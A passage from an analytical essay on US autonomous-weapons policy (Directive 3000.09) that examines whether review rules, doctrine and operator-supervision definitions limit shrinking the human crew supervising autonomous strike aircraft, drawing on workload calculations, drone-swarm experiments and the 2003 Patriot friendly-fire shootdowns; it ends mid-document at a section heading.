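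On the permissive reading, the commander has already exercised judgment by choosing the area, the time and the kind of target, knowing how the aircraft behave. The operator is an additional safeguard, and weakening it does not undo the commander's decision. Even if the standard requires judgment by both commanders and operators, the unit's operator exercises it by deciding to send the aircraft into the area. Horowitz's missile example supports this, because he counts the launch itself as the operator's judgment.

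The directive's wording fits the permissive reading better. The standard refers to the use of force in general and doesn't mention individual attacks. In 2018 the United States described the standard as a deliberate choice to permit weapons that make targeting "decisions". The standard also covers unsupervised weapons, which couldn't comply if an operator had to look at each attack.

But on Horowitz's account the commander's decision must be informed, a condition of the permissive reading that its supporters can easily overlook. Crew size is one of the things the commander needs to know. In the earlier invented figures, a five-person crew let one wrong attack in 100 through, and a lone operator let three through. A commander who launches with the lone operator but still expects one wrong attack has misjudged the risk, and has to decide again for the crew that will be watching. A commander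 who expects three and accepts them has exercised judgment in the sense the government describes. The decision could still break the law of war or leave unintended engagements above an acceptable level, but those are separate requirements.

On the best reading, the standard requires a new, informed decision about the smaller crew but does not by itself require more operators. The strongest argument against the unit's plan based on the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is that a commander with no evidence about how a lone operator performs would struggle to make that decision properly.

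### Doctrine and the targeting publication of April 2026

The directive leaves the level of judgment open, so doctrine and tactics, techniques, and procedures (TTPs) determine much of what counts as appropriate in practice. A change in doctrine can therefore change the standard even if the directive stays the same.

The Pentagon made such a change in April 2026, when it approved a revised publication on joint targeting, the procedures American forces use to decide what to attack. According to a Bloomberg report that NDTV republished in June, a new chapter on the future of targeting describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The publication contrasts these with current "human in the loop" systems, in which a person starts the action. It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems. The document is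 unclassified but not public, so outsiders must rely on Bloomberg's account.

The publication also warns forces against over-relying on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix says that automation does not replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their area, and for following the law of war. The publication acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but according to Bloomberg it does not supply them.

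A Pentagon official replied that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The publication describes a possible future and the official described present practice, so the two may not conflict. But the official promised more than the directive requires, since the directive has no rule about a human in the loop. The phrase "critical operational decisions" is also open to interpretation. If it means sending the aircraft into the area, then a human is in the loop under the unit's plan, whether one operator or five are watching afterwards.

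The unit could cite the new chapter in favour of its plan, because the chapter describes an AI that starts an attack while a person monitors it, which is close to what the unit's aircraft do. That argument would be weak, because the chapter concerns the future and "human monitoring" describes the lone operator only if that person can follow what the aircraft are doing. An opponent could also cite the warning about over-reliance. Bloomberg's account mentions no number of operators, so neither side could use it to settle the ratio of operators to aircraft. A limit in the weapon's own TTPs would settle the ratio, at least until the service rewrote them.

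## Whether the senior review looks at crew size

No criterion in the senior review mentions crew size. The reviewing officials, who come from outside the service that wants the weapon, check its tactics, techniques and procedures, training and design against the human judgment standard. They could question a crew plan, and two of the criteria give them good grounds to. But many weapons that one person could supervise in large numbers never go through the review. The 2023 version of the review still applied at the end of September 2026, when the Pentagon had not yet published its update, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language article that relays Washington Post reporting.

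### The steps in the flow chart

The flow chart in the 2023 Department of Defense text begins when someone proposes an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, or a modified version of one, for formal development or fielding. Four questions settle whether the weapon needs the senior review:

- Does an earlier senior approval already cover the weapon, or does the service intend to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon?
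- Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people) and defends crewed platforms or installations against time-critical or saturation attacks?
- Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks only materiel and defends uncrewed vehicles or vessels?
- Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of electronic attack, against materiel?

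The service must submit the weapon for review if all four answers are "no". Otherwise, it can go ahead under the ordinary acquisition rules. All four answers are "no" for the twenty aircraft in the hypothetical case, because they are new, choose their own targets, hunt instead of defending anything, and use lethal force.

The heads of the military departments, the commander of Special Operations Command and the directors of the defence agencies are responsible for submitting weapons for senior review. The organisation that wants a weapon therefore makes the initial judgment about whether it needs a review. Human Rights Watch complained in 2023 that it was unclear who decides this. The directive partly resolves this, because it requires acquisition rules to mandate a written record whenever someone decides that a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. But it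 does not require anybody to send that record to the senior reviewers.

The review also starts fairly late in a weapon's life, around the start of formal development. Formal development begins at Milestone B, the decision to start detailed engineering, for major programmes and after the preliminary design review for smaller ones. According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz told reporters in January 2023 that the directive's review process does not cover the science and technology phase, which includes laboratory work and field experiments. The definition of fielding also excludes tests and exercises. A unit could therefore fly the twenty aircraft with one operator in an exercise without asking any senior official, and might use the exercise to gather evidence for a smaller crew.

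Before formal development, the weapon needs approval from the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-ranking American military officer. They must verify seven things:

- the design allows appropriate human judgment
- attacks stay within the intended time and area, or else the weapon stops or obtains operator input
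- the design and the plan for using the weapon account for risks to non-targets
- the design minimises failures
- plans exist for realistic testing
- plans exist for following the department's AI principles
- lawyers have completed a preliminary review

Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the research official, and the three reviewers look at results as well as plans. They verify that the service has shown that people can exercise judgment when using the finished weapon, and that it has safety and cybersecurity measures and a way to monitor changes that could cause failures. They check that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct bad behaviour. They also check the training, the interface, the use of AI and the final legal review.

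All three officials must approve at each stage, so one sceptic can hold up a weapon.

### Where crew size could come in

Imagine that the service had wanted one operator for all twenty aircraft from the beginning and had submitted that plan for review.

Before development, the criterion on human judgment is the one that could lead reviewers to consider crew size. They must verify that the design allows commanders and operators to exercise that judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon". The 2012 version of the directive did not contain those words, so reviewers had to consider only whether the design had the necessary capabilities. A reviewer can now argue that a crew of one is part of the planned employment, and that a design suited to five operators may not suit one.

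The service could reply that the sentence is still about the "system design", which a smaller crew does not change. The plan may also lack detail at this stage, since a service that has not yet decided on a crew can describe how it envisions using the aircraft without giving a ratio.

The criterion on risks to non-targets, also new in 2023, gives a determined reviewer some further grounds to examine crew size. It covers the combination of the design and the concept of employment, including "other relevant processes or measures". If the service expects operators to catch some of the software's mistakes, their supervision is one of those measures. In the earlier invented figures, five operators stopped four of five wrong attacks and a lone operator stopped two. A service that claimed the five-operator result while planning to use one operator would give the reviewers too low an estimate of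 the risk.

The case for looking at crew size is stronger in the review before fielding. The reviewers must verify that the weapon's capabilities, interfaces, doctrine, TTPs and training "have been demonstrated to allow" appropriate human judgment. Any demonstration uses a crew of some size, and if five people operated the weapon when the TTPs call for one, the service has not demonstrated the method it intends to use.

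A demonstration with the right crew can still be too easy if the attacks are spread out. Suppose the lone operator again needs 20 seconds to check each attack, and each of the twenty aircraft attacks once. The checks take 400 seconds in total. If the attacks are spread over an hour, the operator has plenty of time, but if they all come within five minutes, the operator can check only 15 of them. The criterion on human judgment does not specify which pace the service has to demonstrate. A separate criterion requires tests under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and a reviewer could cite it to reject the slower exercise.

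There is a good deal of crew evidence that a reviewer could request:

- the number of operators on each shift, how many aircraft each would watch, and what other duties they would have
- the largest number of attacks the service expects at one time
- test records from a crew of the planned size, including how many wrong attacks it stopped
- results from tests at night, under jamming or near the end of a long shift
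- the arrangements for when an operator leaves the console or falls ill

Reviewers could also refuse to approve a crew smaller than the one in the tests. The directive refers to the "scope" of a previous approval, so they could presumably include a 1:4 ratio in that scope. Whether a later reduction in crew would need a new review is a separate question.

Nothing requires the senior reviewers to examine crew size. The directive does not require the service to submit a crew plan, and it does not explain how reviewers should "verify" a criterion, so they could accept a written assurance from the service. Someone at this level would probably ask how many humans are supposed to exercise the human judgment, but whether that happens depends on who holds the posts and how much time they have.

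### The people and tests behind the review

The reviewers rely on evidence that others prepare. The services run most of the tests, while the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the standards for realistic operational testing. DOT&E approves the test plans for major programmes and any others under its oversight, and evaluates whether those weapons met the standards. Because it is not part of the service that wants the weapon, it is the most likely source of independent evidence about the weapon's crew.

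In 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its operational testing office. The review criteria did not change, and the services must still test their weapons, but fewer people are now available to notice when a test used five operators and the service plans to use one. The cut may matter less for weapons outside the office's oversight, because the services were already judging those tests themselves. The department does not discuss individual reviews, so outsiders cannot tell whether the cut has weakened any of them.

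The staff who help with the AI criteria are also few. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the division that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February. The article covers an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, on a survey of officials from ten Pentagon AI projects. Four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.

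This evidence covers only ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Some of the ten were at an early stage, and they included surveillance and planning tools that would not need the senior review. Still, the reviewers must verify that a monitoring regime exists before they approve fielding, and some project officials evidently could not have told them whether one did.

The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, created in 2023, helps the reviewers and, on request, advises a service on whether a weapon needs the review and what problems might come up. Horowitz called it "essentially a clearing house" in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that its usefulness would depend a lot on who sat on it.

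The group includes neither the Under Secretary for Personnel and Readiness nor J1, the Joint Staff's manpower and personnel directorate. The absence of the offices that mainly handle personnel is an obvious gap for questions about crew size.

It can still raise the subject. Its task is to help reviewers consider "the full range of relevant DoD interests", which is broad enough to include workload, and DOT&E is a member. Members could also invite a manpower specialist to brief them. But some members, particularly those who deal with resources and acquisition, may see a smaller crew mainly as a saving, and no member has the specific job of arguing against that view.

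### Weapons that escape the review

The department kept the 2012 exemptions in 2023, widened the ones for defensive weapons and added one for the defence of uncrewed vehicles.

| Type of weapon | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | Exempt, but on uncrewed platforms they had to be unable to choose new targets after losing communications | Exempt, if the service intends no autonomous mode |
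| Defence of installations with people in them | Exempt if human-supervised, used against time-critical or saturation attacks, and not selecting people as targets | Exempt if operator-supervised, used against such attacks, and aimed at materiel; the weapon can be somewhere else on a network |
| Defence of crewed platforms | Exempt on the same terms, for weapons on board | Exempt on the same terms, for weapons on board or on a network |
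| Defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | No exemption | Exempt if operator-supervised and aimed at materiel |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel | Exempt | Exempt |

The defensive exemptions make sense for systems such as the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot, which have automatic modes for salvos that come too fast for a person to handle. The exemptions require an operator who can supervise the weapon, but they don't limit how many weapons that operator supervises. They also apply when an operator is most likely to be overloaded, during a saturation attack meant to overwhelm the defence.

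Paul Scharre pointed out to Breaking Defense that the 2023 text extends the installation exemption to networked defence, where the weapon is not at the site it protects. This makes smaller crews easier to arrange. If three bases each have a launcher and an operator, the service could connect all three launchers to one console and keep one operator, whose workload would be heaviest if missiles approached all three bases at once. The exemption would cover both arrangements.

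Breaking Defense added that a networked weapon could still fire if the network failed and its remote operator could see nothing. That could save lives if an enemy jammed the network before a missile attack, but it could also lead to deaths if the weapon malfunctioned, as Patriot launchers did in 2003. The definition of an operator-supervised weapon offers some protection, because operators must be able to stop an engagement even when the weapon fails. A design that regularly lost contact with its only supervisor would fit that definition poorly.

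The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is broader in one respect, because it does not require the attack to be time-critical or a saturation attack. Kallenborn argued that "defending" could cover almost any use of weapons by a drone in enemy territory. His example was a supply-carrying robot dog with an autonomous cannon to protect itself. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them as long as it did not target people, although tanks usually have people inside.

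The same reasoning could apply to the invented aircraft. If the unit used them to escort a convoy of driverless lorries and attack enemy vehicles that threatened it, the service could claim the exemption, even with one operator for all twenty. The version that hunts vehicles inside a marked area needs two senior approvals, although its aircraft, software and operator's screen would be the same. A strict lawyer might answer that defending a convoy means stopping an attack on it, not searching for targets nearby. But the directive does not define "defending", so the service could argue otherwise.

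Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's other requirements, including the human judgment standard, realistic testing, operator training and legal review. But they skip the review by three senior officials, who might have asked why one person was monitoring so much.

### One operator, twelve targets a minute

A weapon with a small crew can easily qualify for the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons. For example, software could find possible targets and propose twelve a minute to a single operator, who would have five seconds to approve or reject each one. Armed drones would attack only the targets the operator approved.

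This is a semi-autonomous weapon, because the operator still selects every target. The system therefore needs no senior review, however quickly the proposals arrive.

If one feature changed, so that each attack went ahead after five seconds unless the operator cancelled it, the weapon would become autonomous. The service would then need senior approval before formal development and again before fielding, unless a defensive exemption applied. The operator would still have the same screen and the same five seconds. The change would make the weapon less safe, because attacks would continue if the operator looked away. But requiring a click does little to protect people whom the operator hastily approves as targets. Ten minutes of work produces 120 proposals, and if 5% are wrong, an operator who approves everything will authorise six wrong ones.

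Witnesses raised this problem before the House's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in September 2026. According to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told members that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She questioned whether a person supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and step in before it caused harm. She was arguing from the war in Ukraine, where she said AI had cut decision times from hours to minutes, which is still far longer than five seconds.

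In 2018 the US delegation accepted that an operator who approves recommendations by reflex exercises little judgment. The twelve-a-minute console could therefore violate the human judgment standard, yet the three officials who verify that standard would never see it. The service's own testers, trainers and commanders would have to catch the problem.

Classification also depends on what the service intends, as the Altius example from Just Security showed. The directive requires a review for weapons with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, and it exempts a semi-autonomous weapon only if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function" autonomously. It's less clear whether a weapon needs review if its software contains an autonomous mode that the service has ordered troops not to use.

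If the unit had its one operator choose every enemy formation for the twenty aircraft, the senior reviewers would also have no occasion to ask about the operator's extra work.

### The waiver for urgent military need

In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the senior approvals a weapon would otherwise need, along with their criteria. Under the 2023 text, the Vice Chairman or any one of the Under Secretaries for Policy, for Acquisition and Sustainment, or for Research and Engineering may request the waiver. The 2012 text named three officials joined by "and", which suggests that they had to request it together.

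The 2012 text also stated that a waiver could not remove the legal review. The 2023 sentence drops that exception, but a separate paragraph still requires legal reviews of all these weapons. The waiver doesn't cover that requirement, the human judgment standard, the testing duty or the certification of operators.

A war that creates an urgent need for twenty more aircraft may also create a shortage of people to watch them, so the waiver is likely to matter when crews are already short. The Deputy Secretary could make a waiver conditional on a minimum crew, but the directive does not require any conditions or limit how long a waiver lasts.

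### What is public about the reviews

Very little is public about how the review has worked. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Breaking Defense suggested that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for a review or the department had waived the review for any that did. The first explanation is easy to believe, because weapons such as Aegis and Phalanx could use the defensive exemption and most others kept an operator in charge of selecting targets.

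Officials became less open after that. At a briefing for civil society groups in January 2023, an official would not tell Human Rights Watch and others whether any weapon had gone through the review, saying only that the department was "constantly having conversations" about which weapons fell under the directive. That summer Horowitz gave DefenseScoop a similar answer. In August 2023 a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy said slightly more, telling the outlet that the department had "started that process" and was applying the rigour of the new text, but that the details were classified. A month later a spokesperson again declined to comment on any particular weapon.

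The expert's remark is the best public sign that reviews have taken place, and it comes from one unnamed official. It does not show how many weapons the reviewers have considered or whether they have refused any. The Congressional Research Service wrote in March 2026 that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether reviewers have ever asked about crew size or rejected a weapon because its crew was too small.

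Some of this secrecy may be justified, since an enemy who knew how many aircraft one operator watched would know how many to provoke at once. But that is a weaker reason for withholding the number of reviews or refusals than for withholding the details of a crew plan.

### What Congress receives

Congress responded in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025. Its section *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems* requires the Secretary of Defense to report to the congressional defence committees every year from 2025 to 2029. Each report must list the lethal autonomous weapons that senior officials have approved under the directive, those that received a waiver, those still under review and those that were not approved, along with the dates of approvals and waivers. DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024)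 linked the requirement to the Pentagon's silence about which weapons had gone through the review.

The initial report was due by 31 December 2025 and had to cover all earlier periods the Secretary considered relevant. The Congressional Research Service described the reporting requirement three months after that deadline but did not mention whether the report had arrived. The reports must be unclassified, though the department may put material in a classified annex. The act does not require anyone to publish the reports.

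A year later, the U.S. Congress' *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, part of the fiscal 2026 act, went further by requiring the Secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver. The notice must explain the reason, describe the weapon and give the waiver's expected duration. The same section added legal reviews to the annual reports. The fiscal 2024 act already required notice within 30 days of changes to the directive itself.

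These laws would let members of Congress find out whether the review has any effect. If the lists showed dozens of approvals and no refusals, members might reasonably ask how closely the reviewers were looking, although a service may also withdraw or fix a weak proposal before anyone refuses it. The lists would reveal much less about crews, because they need not include the number of operators. Weapons that use an exemption need not be listed at all, so the console with twelve targets a minute would be missing. The twenty aircraft would appear as an approved system with a date, and a committee member would have to ask whether the reviewers had approved five operators or one.

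## Testing whether the operator can still intervene

The directive comes closest to limiting an operator's workload in a glossary entry. The Department of Defense defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed to let operators intervene and end engagements, even when the weapon fails, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". That phrase sets a deadline, and whether operators can meet it depends on what else they have to do. If an operator is checking one aircraft's target while another aircraft strikes a bus, the abort button offered no real chance to prevent the strike. The entry therefore suggests testing whether, under the unit's plan, one person supervising twenty aircraft can still stop a wrong attack in time.

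### How far the definition goes

The glossary gives this reading some support. Its entry for autonomous weapon systems describes operator-supervised ones only as allowing operators "to override operation of the weapon system", which a working abort button would satisfy. The entry for operator-supervised weapons adds the deadline and the level of damage, and these would add little if a button were enough.

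The definition covers only what the weapon "is designed" to provide, so the unit's lawyers could again reply that a smaller crew doesn't change the design. The opponent could answer that a console built for four aircraft per person isn't designed for twenty, but this is convincing only if the design documents record the intended crew or the console visibly fails with more aircraft.

The definition also sets no time limit or success rate. If the lone operator stops half of the wrong attacks, someone still has to decide whether the damage from the other half is unacceptable.

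A more serious limitation is that the definition only sorts weapons into classes. A weapon that does not meet it becomes an autonomous weapon without effective supervision, which the department can still field if senior officials approve. A missile that nobody can recall after launch never had to meet the definition. The unit's aircraft need senior approval whether or not they count as operator-supervised, so losing the label would not by itself stop the plan. The label matters more for defensive weapons, which are exempt from the senior review only if they have it.

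For the unit, the result of such a test is mainly evidence of whether unintended engagements will stay at acceptable levels and whether the commander's decision to launch was informed.

### The operator's average load

Whether one person can keep up depends on how often the aircraft attack and how long each judgment takes. Suppose, as invented figures, that each aircraft picks a target every ten minutes and an operator needs 30 seconds to judge whether it is the right one. Each aircraft then takes up 0.5 ÷ 10 = 5% of the operator's time. Supervising four aircraft would take 20% of that time, and supervising 20 would take all of it, leaving none to answer the radio or check fuel.

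Nobody can work like that for long, so a planner would limit the share of time an operator is busy. If that limit were 70%, which is also an assumption and not a Pentagon figure, one operator could supervise 70 ÷ 5 = 14 aircraft, and the unit would need a second person for the rest. Two operators with ten aircraft each would be busy half of the time. On average load alone, the unit's plan fails, but the unit would need only two operators, not five.

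Even 14 aircraft may be too many, because attacks rarely come at regular intervals. If they come at random and the operator takes them in order, some have to wait. Queueing theory gives the average wait as 30 seconds × load ÷ (2 × (1 − load)). Suppose also that the operator can abort during the 60 seconds between an aircraft choosing a target and striking it.

| Aircraft per operator | Share of time busy | Average wait before the operator looks | Average time until a decision |
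|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 4 seconds | 34 seconds |
| 10 | 50% | 15 seconds | 45 seconds |
| 14 | 70% | 35 seconds | 65 seconds |
| 19 | 95% | 285 seconds | 315 seconds |
| 20 | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

With 14 aircraft, the operator's decision comes an average of five seconds after the strike. The formula assumes the operator judges every attack, so it overstates the wait for someone who skips attacks that are already too late to stop, though the skipped attacks go ahead unchecked.

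These results depend heavily on the 30-second judgment time. If a judgment takes 20 seconds, the lone operator is busy 67% of the time, and the unit's plan fits under the 70% ceiling. If it takes 45 seconds, each aircraft uses 7.5% of the operator's time, and the ceiling allows only nine aircraft. The unit and its critics could therefore agree on the method and still reach opposite answers, so someone should time real operators judging real images before the two sides argue about aircraft-to-operator ratios.

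### The fan-out formula

Researchers similarly calculate how many robots one person can control, a number they call fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* treats it as one of several measures of how much attention a robot demands. The formula in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014) uses neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below a set level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring its performance back up.

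Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

In the hypothetical case, each aircraft runs for 9.5 minutes without attention and then needs half a minute of the operator's time. While one aircraft runs by itself, the operator can attend to 9.5 ÷ 0.5 = 19 others, which makes 20 in total. This matches the limit at 100% load above because both calculations divide a ten-minute cycle into half-minute pieces, so the match doesn't confirm either result.

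The formula gives a theoretical upper bound for independent, identical vehicles. It leaves out the time an operator needs to switch to another aircraft and work out what it is doing. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* uses activity time, which is how long a robot can act effectively before it needs a new command, and describes how to measure it.

Activity time and interaction time are still the basis for estimating how many drones one person can control, according to *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality display for supervising drone fleets. The paper also warns that larger fleets can raise an operator's workload and weaken situational awareness, the ability to notice what matters, understand it and anticipate what comes next. Many existing displays make the operator piece this together from separate camera feeds, maps and status panels. In the hypothetical case, the 30 seconds might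 be enough for someone who already knows the area an aircraft is searching, but not for someone who was just watching a different part of town.

More seriously, the formula measures the wrong kind of failure for these aircraft. An ordinary robot becomes less productive when neglected, but an operator-supervised weapon keeps working and may attack a civilian lorry. A fan-out of 20 could mean that all twenty aircraft stay busy, even if the operator's decisions come too late.

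### When many aircraft attack together

An operator's average workload can be low even when supervision fails. Suppose that in an otherwise quiet hour, 12 of the twenty aircraft find the same column of vehicles and pick targets at the same moment. Judging each target takes 30 seconds, so a lone operator is busy for six minutes, or 10% of the hour, which is well under any sensible workload limit. But each aircraft strikes after 60 seconds, so the operator can judge only two targets in time, and the other ten attacks go ahead without review.

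Five operators can judge ten of the 12 if they share the work. If each operator is instead assigned a fixed set of four aircraft, and the 12 all belong to three operators, those three can judge only six while the other two have nothing to judge. A rule that sets only the number of operators would miss this effect of how the crew divides its aircraft.

Timing also matters. If the 12 aircraft pick their targets five seconds apart, the last deadline falls almost a minute after the first. One operator could then judge three targets, and five operators sharing the work could judge all 12. The unit could also have the software release the attacks 30 seconds apart. One person could then judge every target in six minutes, but some vehicles would probably drive away in the meantime.

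If 5% of the chosen targets are wrong and operators always recognise a wrong one when they look, the lone operator's 10 unseen attacks per burst include 10 × 5% = 0.5 wrong ones on average. Five operators who share the work let through 0.1 per burst. Over 20 bursts, the lone operator would let through an average of ten wrong attacks and the five operators two.

The best defence of the unit's plan is a single button that aborts every attack at once. One person can press it as easily as five, and it literally gives the operator the ability to end engagements before any damage occurs. If all the aircraft run the same software, it may work well against some faults, since an operator who finds that the first two targets are both school buses has good reason to stop everything. But the button is much less useful against an isolated mistake. If the operator doesn't see ten of the 12 attacks and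 one of those ten is wrong, the operator won't know to press it, and pressing it every time would defeat the purpose of sending the aircraft.

### One person and a hundred robots

Experiments suggest that operators are strained when several events happen at once. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), online participants watched scenarios with several drones and rated their workload on a standard questionnaire. Median scores were 66.0 and 72.5 in the calmer scenarios, and 86.0 and 84.5 in those with simultaneous events. At least one drone also failed to respond correctly in the busier scenarios, so the simultaneous events may not explain the whole difference. The scores measure how hard the work felt, and people can find a task hard and still do it well.

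The best-known field evidence comes from OFFSET, a programme on robot swarms run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) concluded in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. They studied a November 2021 exercise at Fort Campbell, an Army base with a mock town for urban training. The swarms had up to 139 small, inexpensive drones and 44 ground robots, plus up to 100 simulated vehicles. One commander at a time directed the swarm from inside a building, wearing a virtual reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table.

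The commanders started plans prepared before the mission or chose a tactic, such as surveying a building, rather than steering individual robots. The software could pick suitable vehicles nearby and send them. Oregon State University quoted Adams comparing the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments.

To estimate workload, the researchers used a noise meter and fitted each commander with a microphone and a chest strap that measured heart rate, breathing and posture. An algorithm turned these readings into a score every five seconds, and a score of 60 or more counted as overload. Over 12 shifts, 377 of the 12,181 usable scores (about 3%) were overloads. This seems to support the unit's plan, since a hundred robots is five times as many as the lone operator would supervise.

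Here too, overloads were more frequent in busy periods than the average suggests. On the day DARPA brought important visitors, the team launched as many vehicles as it could, and 16.2% of the scores in the first 35 minutes were overloads. The longest continuous overload lasted three minutes and 35 seconds. It came shortly after most of the visitors had left, while the commander was trying to work out which vehicles were still active and which drones needed new batteries. That task is closer to the lone operator's job than launching a prepared plan is. If the hypothetical aircraft picked targets during an overload of that length, three consecutive 60-second abort windows could open and close before it ended.

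The workload figures could be wrong in either direction. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload using an average from a model, even though one commander rated visual workload the largest part of the job. The noise meter failed during every shift with data. But stress seems to have raised physical effort scores even when the commander was not moving much, so some of the overloads may have been caused by nervousness in front of visitors.

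Both commanders had also helped develop the system. They had been on the team since 2017 and used the interface three to eight hours a week. A newly trained soldier would probably do worse.

The staffing figure also counts only the person commanding the swarm. Other team members acted as safety spotters, changed batteries and ran the computer that sent out the commands. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another team in the programme, which had five roles: swarm commander, swarm operator, health engineer, field operations officer and field support. That team's commander did not directly control the swarm. Anyone who cites OFFSET as proof that one person can run a hundred robots should explain who does the other jobs.

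The most important limitation for the unit's plan, though, is that printed codes stood in for targets. The organisers fixed the codes, which were similar to QR codes, to walls and boxes around the mock town to represent hostile fighters, non-combatants, explosives and other things. The robots' software looked up what each code stood for, so the commander didn't have to decide whether a blurred shape was a military lorry or a baker's van, or veto a mistaken attack within a minute. Adams and colleagues showed that one trained person can direct a large swarm through a mission, but they did not measure whether that person could stop its mistakes. Adams said that the work was not a final solution, in a statement reported by The Engineer in *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*.

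Another DARPA programme, CODE, had one mission commander supervise several cooperating aircraft. According to *GURU* (2026), the trials included flights with communications offline and GPS unavailable. These flights are evidence that aircraft can continue a mission when an enemy jams them. But a commander who has lost contact with an armed aircraft can't abort its attack, however many operators there are.

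The original crew of five might not be attentive, because at 1:4 each operator is busy only 20% of the time. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018) describes how people with very low workloads drift into the role of observers and become much less able to correct a failure. They can also take a long time to regain their awareness after an interruption. The best crew for the twenty aircraft may therefore be two or three moderately busy people, but the department could find out only by testing several crew sizes.

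### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the clearest example of supervision failing in combat, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three aircrew. These were two of the 11 engagements (18%) that American Patriot units carried out in that campaign. Two people in a van ran each battery's engagements, so the failures did not come from one person watching too many weapons.

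In its automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it, and operators can also abort a missile in flight. This mode comes close to the department's later definition of an operator-supervised weapon, and in principle its crews could intervene. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied the shootdowns and explained in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) why the crews didn't intervene.

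The software mistook the Tornado for a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew had less than ten seconds to decide, too little time for any realistic crew to make a 30-second judgment. Earlier tests had shown that the software sometimes misidentified aircraft, but the crews' training barely covered this. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the software's errors and, according to Hawley, never tested this assumption.

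After that shootdown, commanders tried to add a safeguard by keeping the launchers on standby, so that no battery could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes how the safeguard failed. Radar interference created a false ballistic missile on the screen, and the officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired by itself. The missile's seeker searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

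An Army board recommended a reprimand for this officer because he had not ended the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crew probably never knew that the missile was heading for an aircraft. If the board was right, the operator could have intervened and failed to, whereas on Hawley's account the ability to intervene existed only in the design. The two views would lead to different conclusions about whether a weapon like this meets the definition.

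More people might have helped in some respects. Hawley quoted an unnamed Army source who concluded that having "two people inside a van" run engagements was no longer viable, and the Army tested a larger coordination centre at battalion level. But Hawley attributed the accidents mainly to overtrust in the software, training by rote drills, inexperienced people in key posts and designers who had not worked out what the operators were supposed to do. He thought it wrong to put too much blame on the crews. This qualifies the American delegation's 2018 statement that operator error often caused such accidents, because other problems led to those errors.

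Other investigators found further causes. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, blamed a poorly performing system for identifying friendly aircraft and weak links between air defence units. It also found that the batteries operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software, in a campaign with nine enemy missile engagements and about 41,000 friendly flights. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills for keeping track of aircraft had "atrophied".

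These cases support a performance test more than a minimum number of operators. A rule requiring two operators for each battery would have changed nothing, because each battery already had two. Hawley also warned that officials had accepted little more than "a warm body" at the console as meeting a requirement for "positive human control." The unit could meet a 1:4 rule with five such people.

Patriot is an imperfect guide to the hypothetical aircraft, which hunt ground vehicles and allow a minute for an abort. It also provides some support for automation. Hawley thinks automatic weapons are necessary against large missile attacks, when operators who interfere too much could be overwhelmed. The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, with no damage or deaths from the nine missiles that threatened defended areas.

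### What a test without real attacks can show

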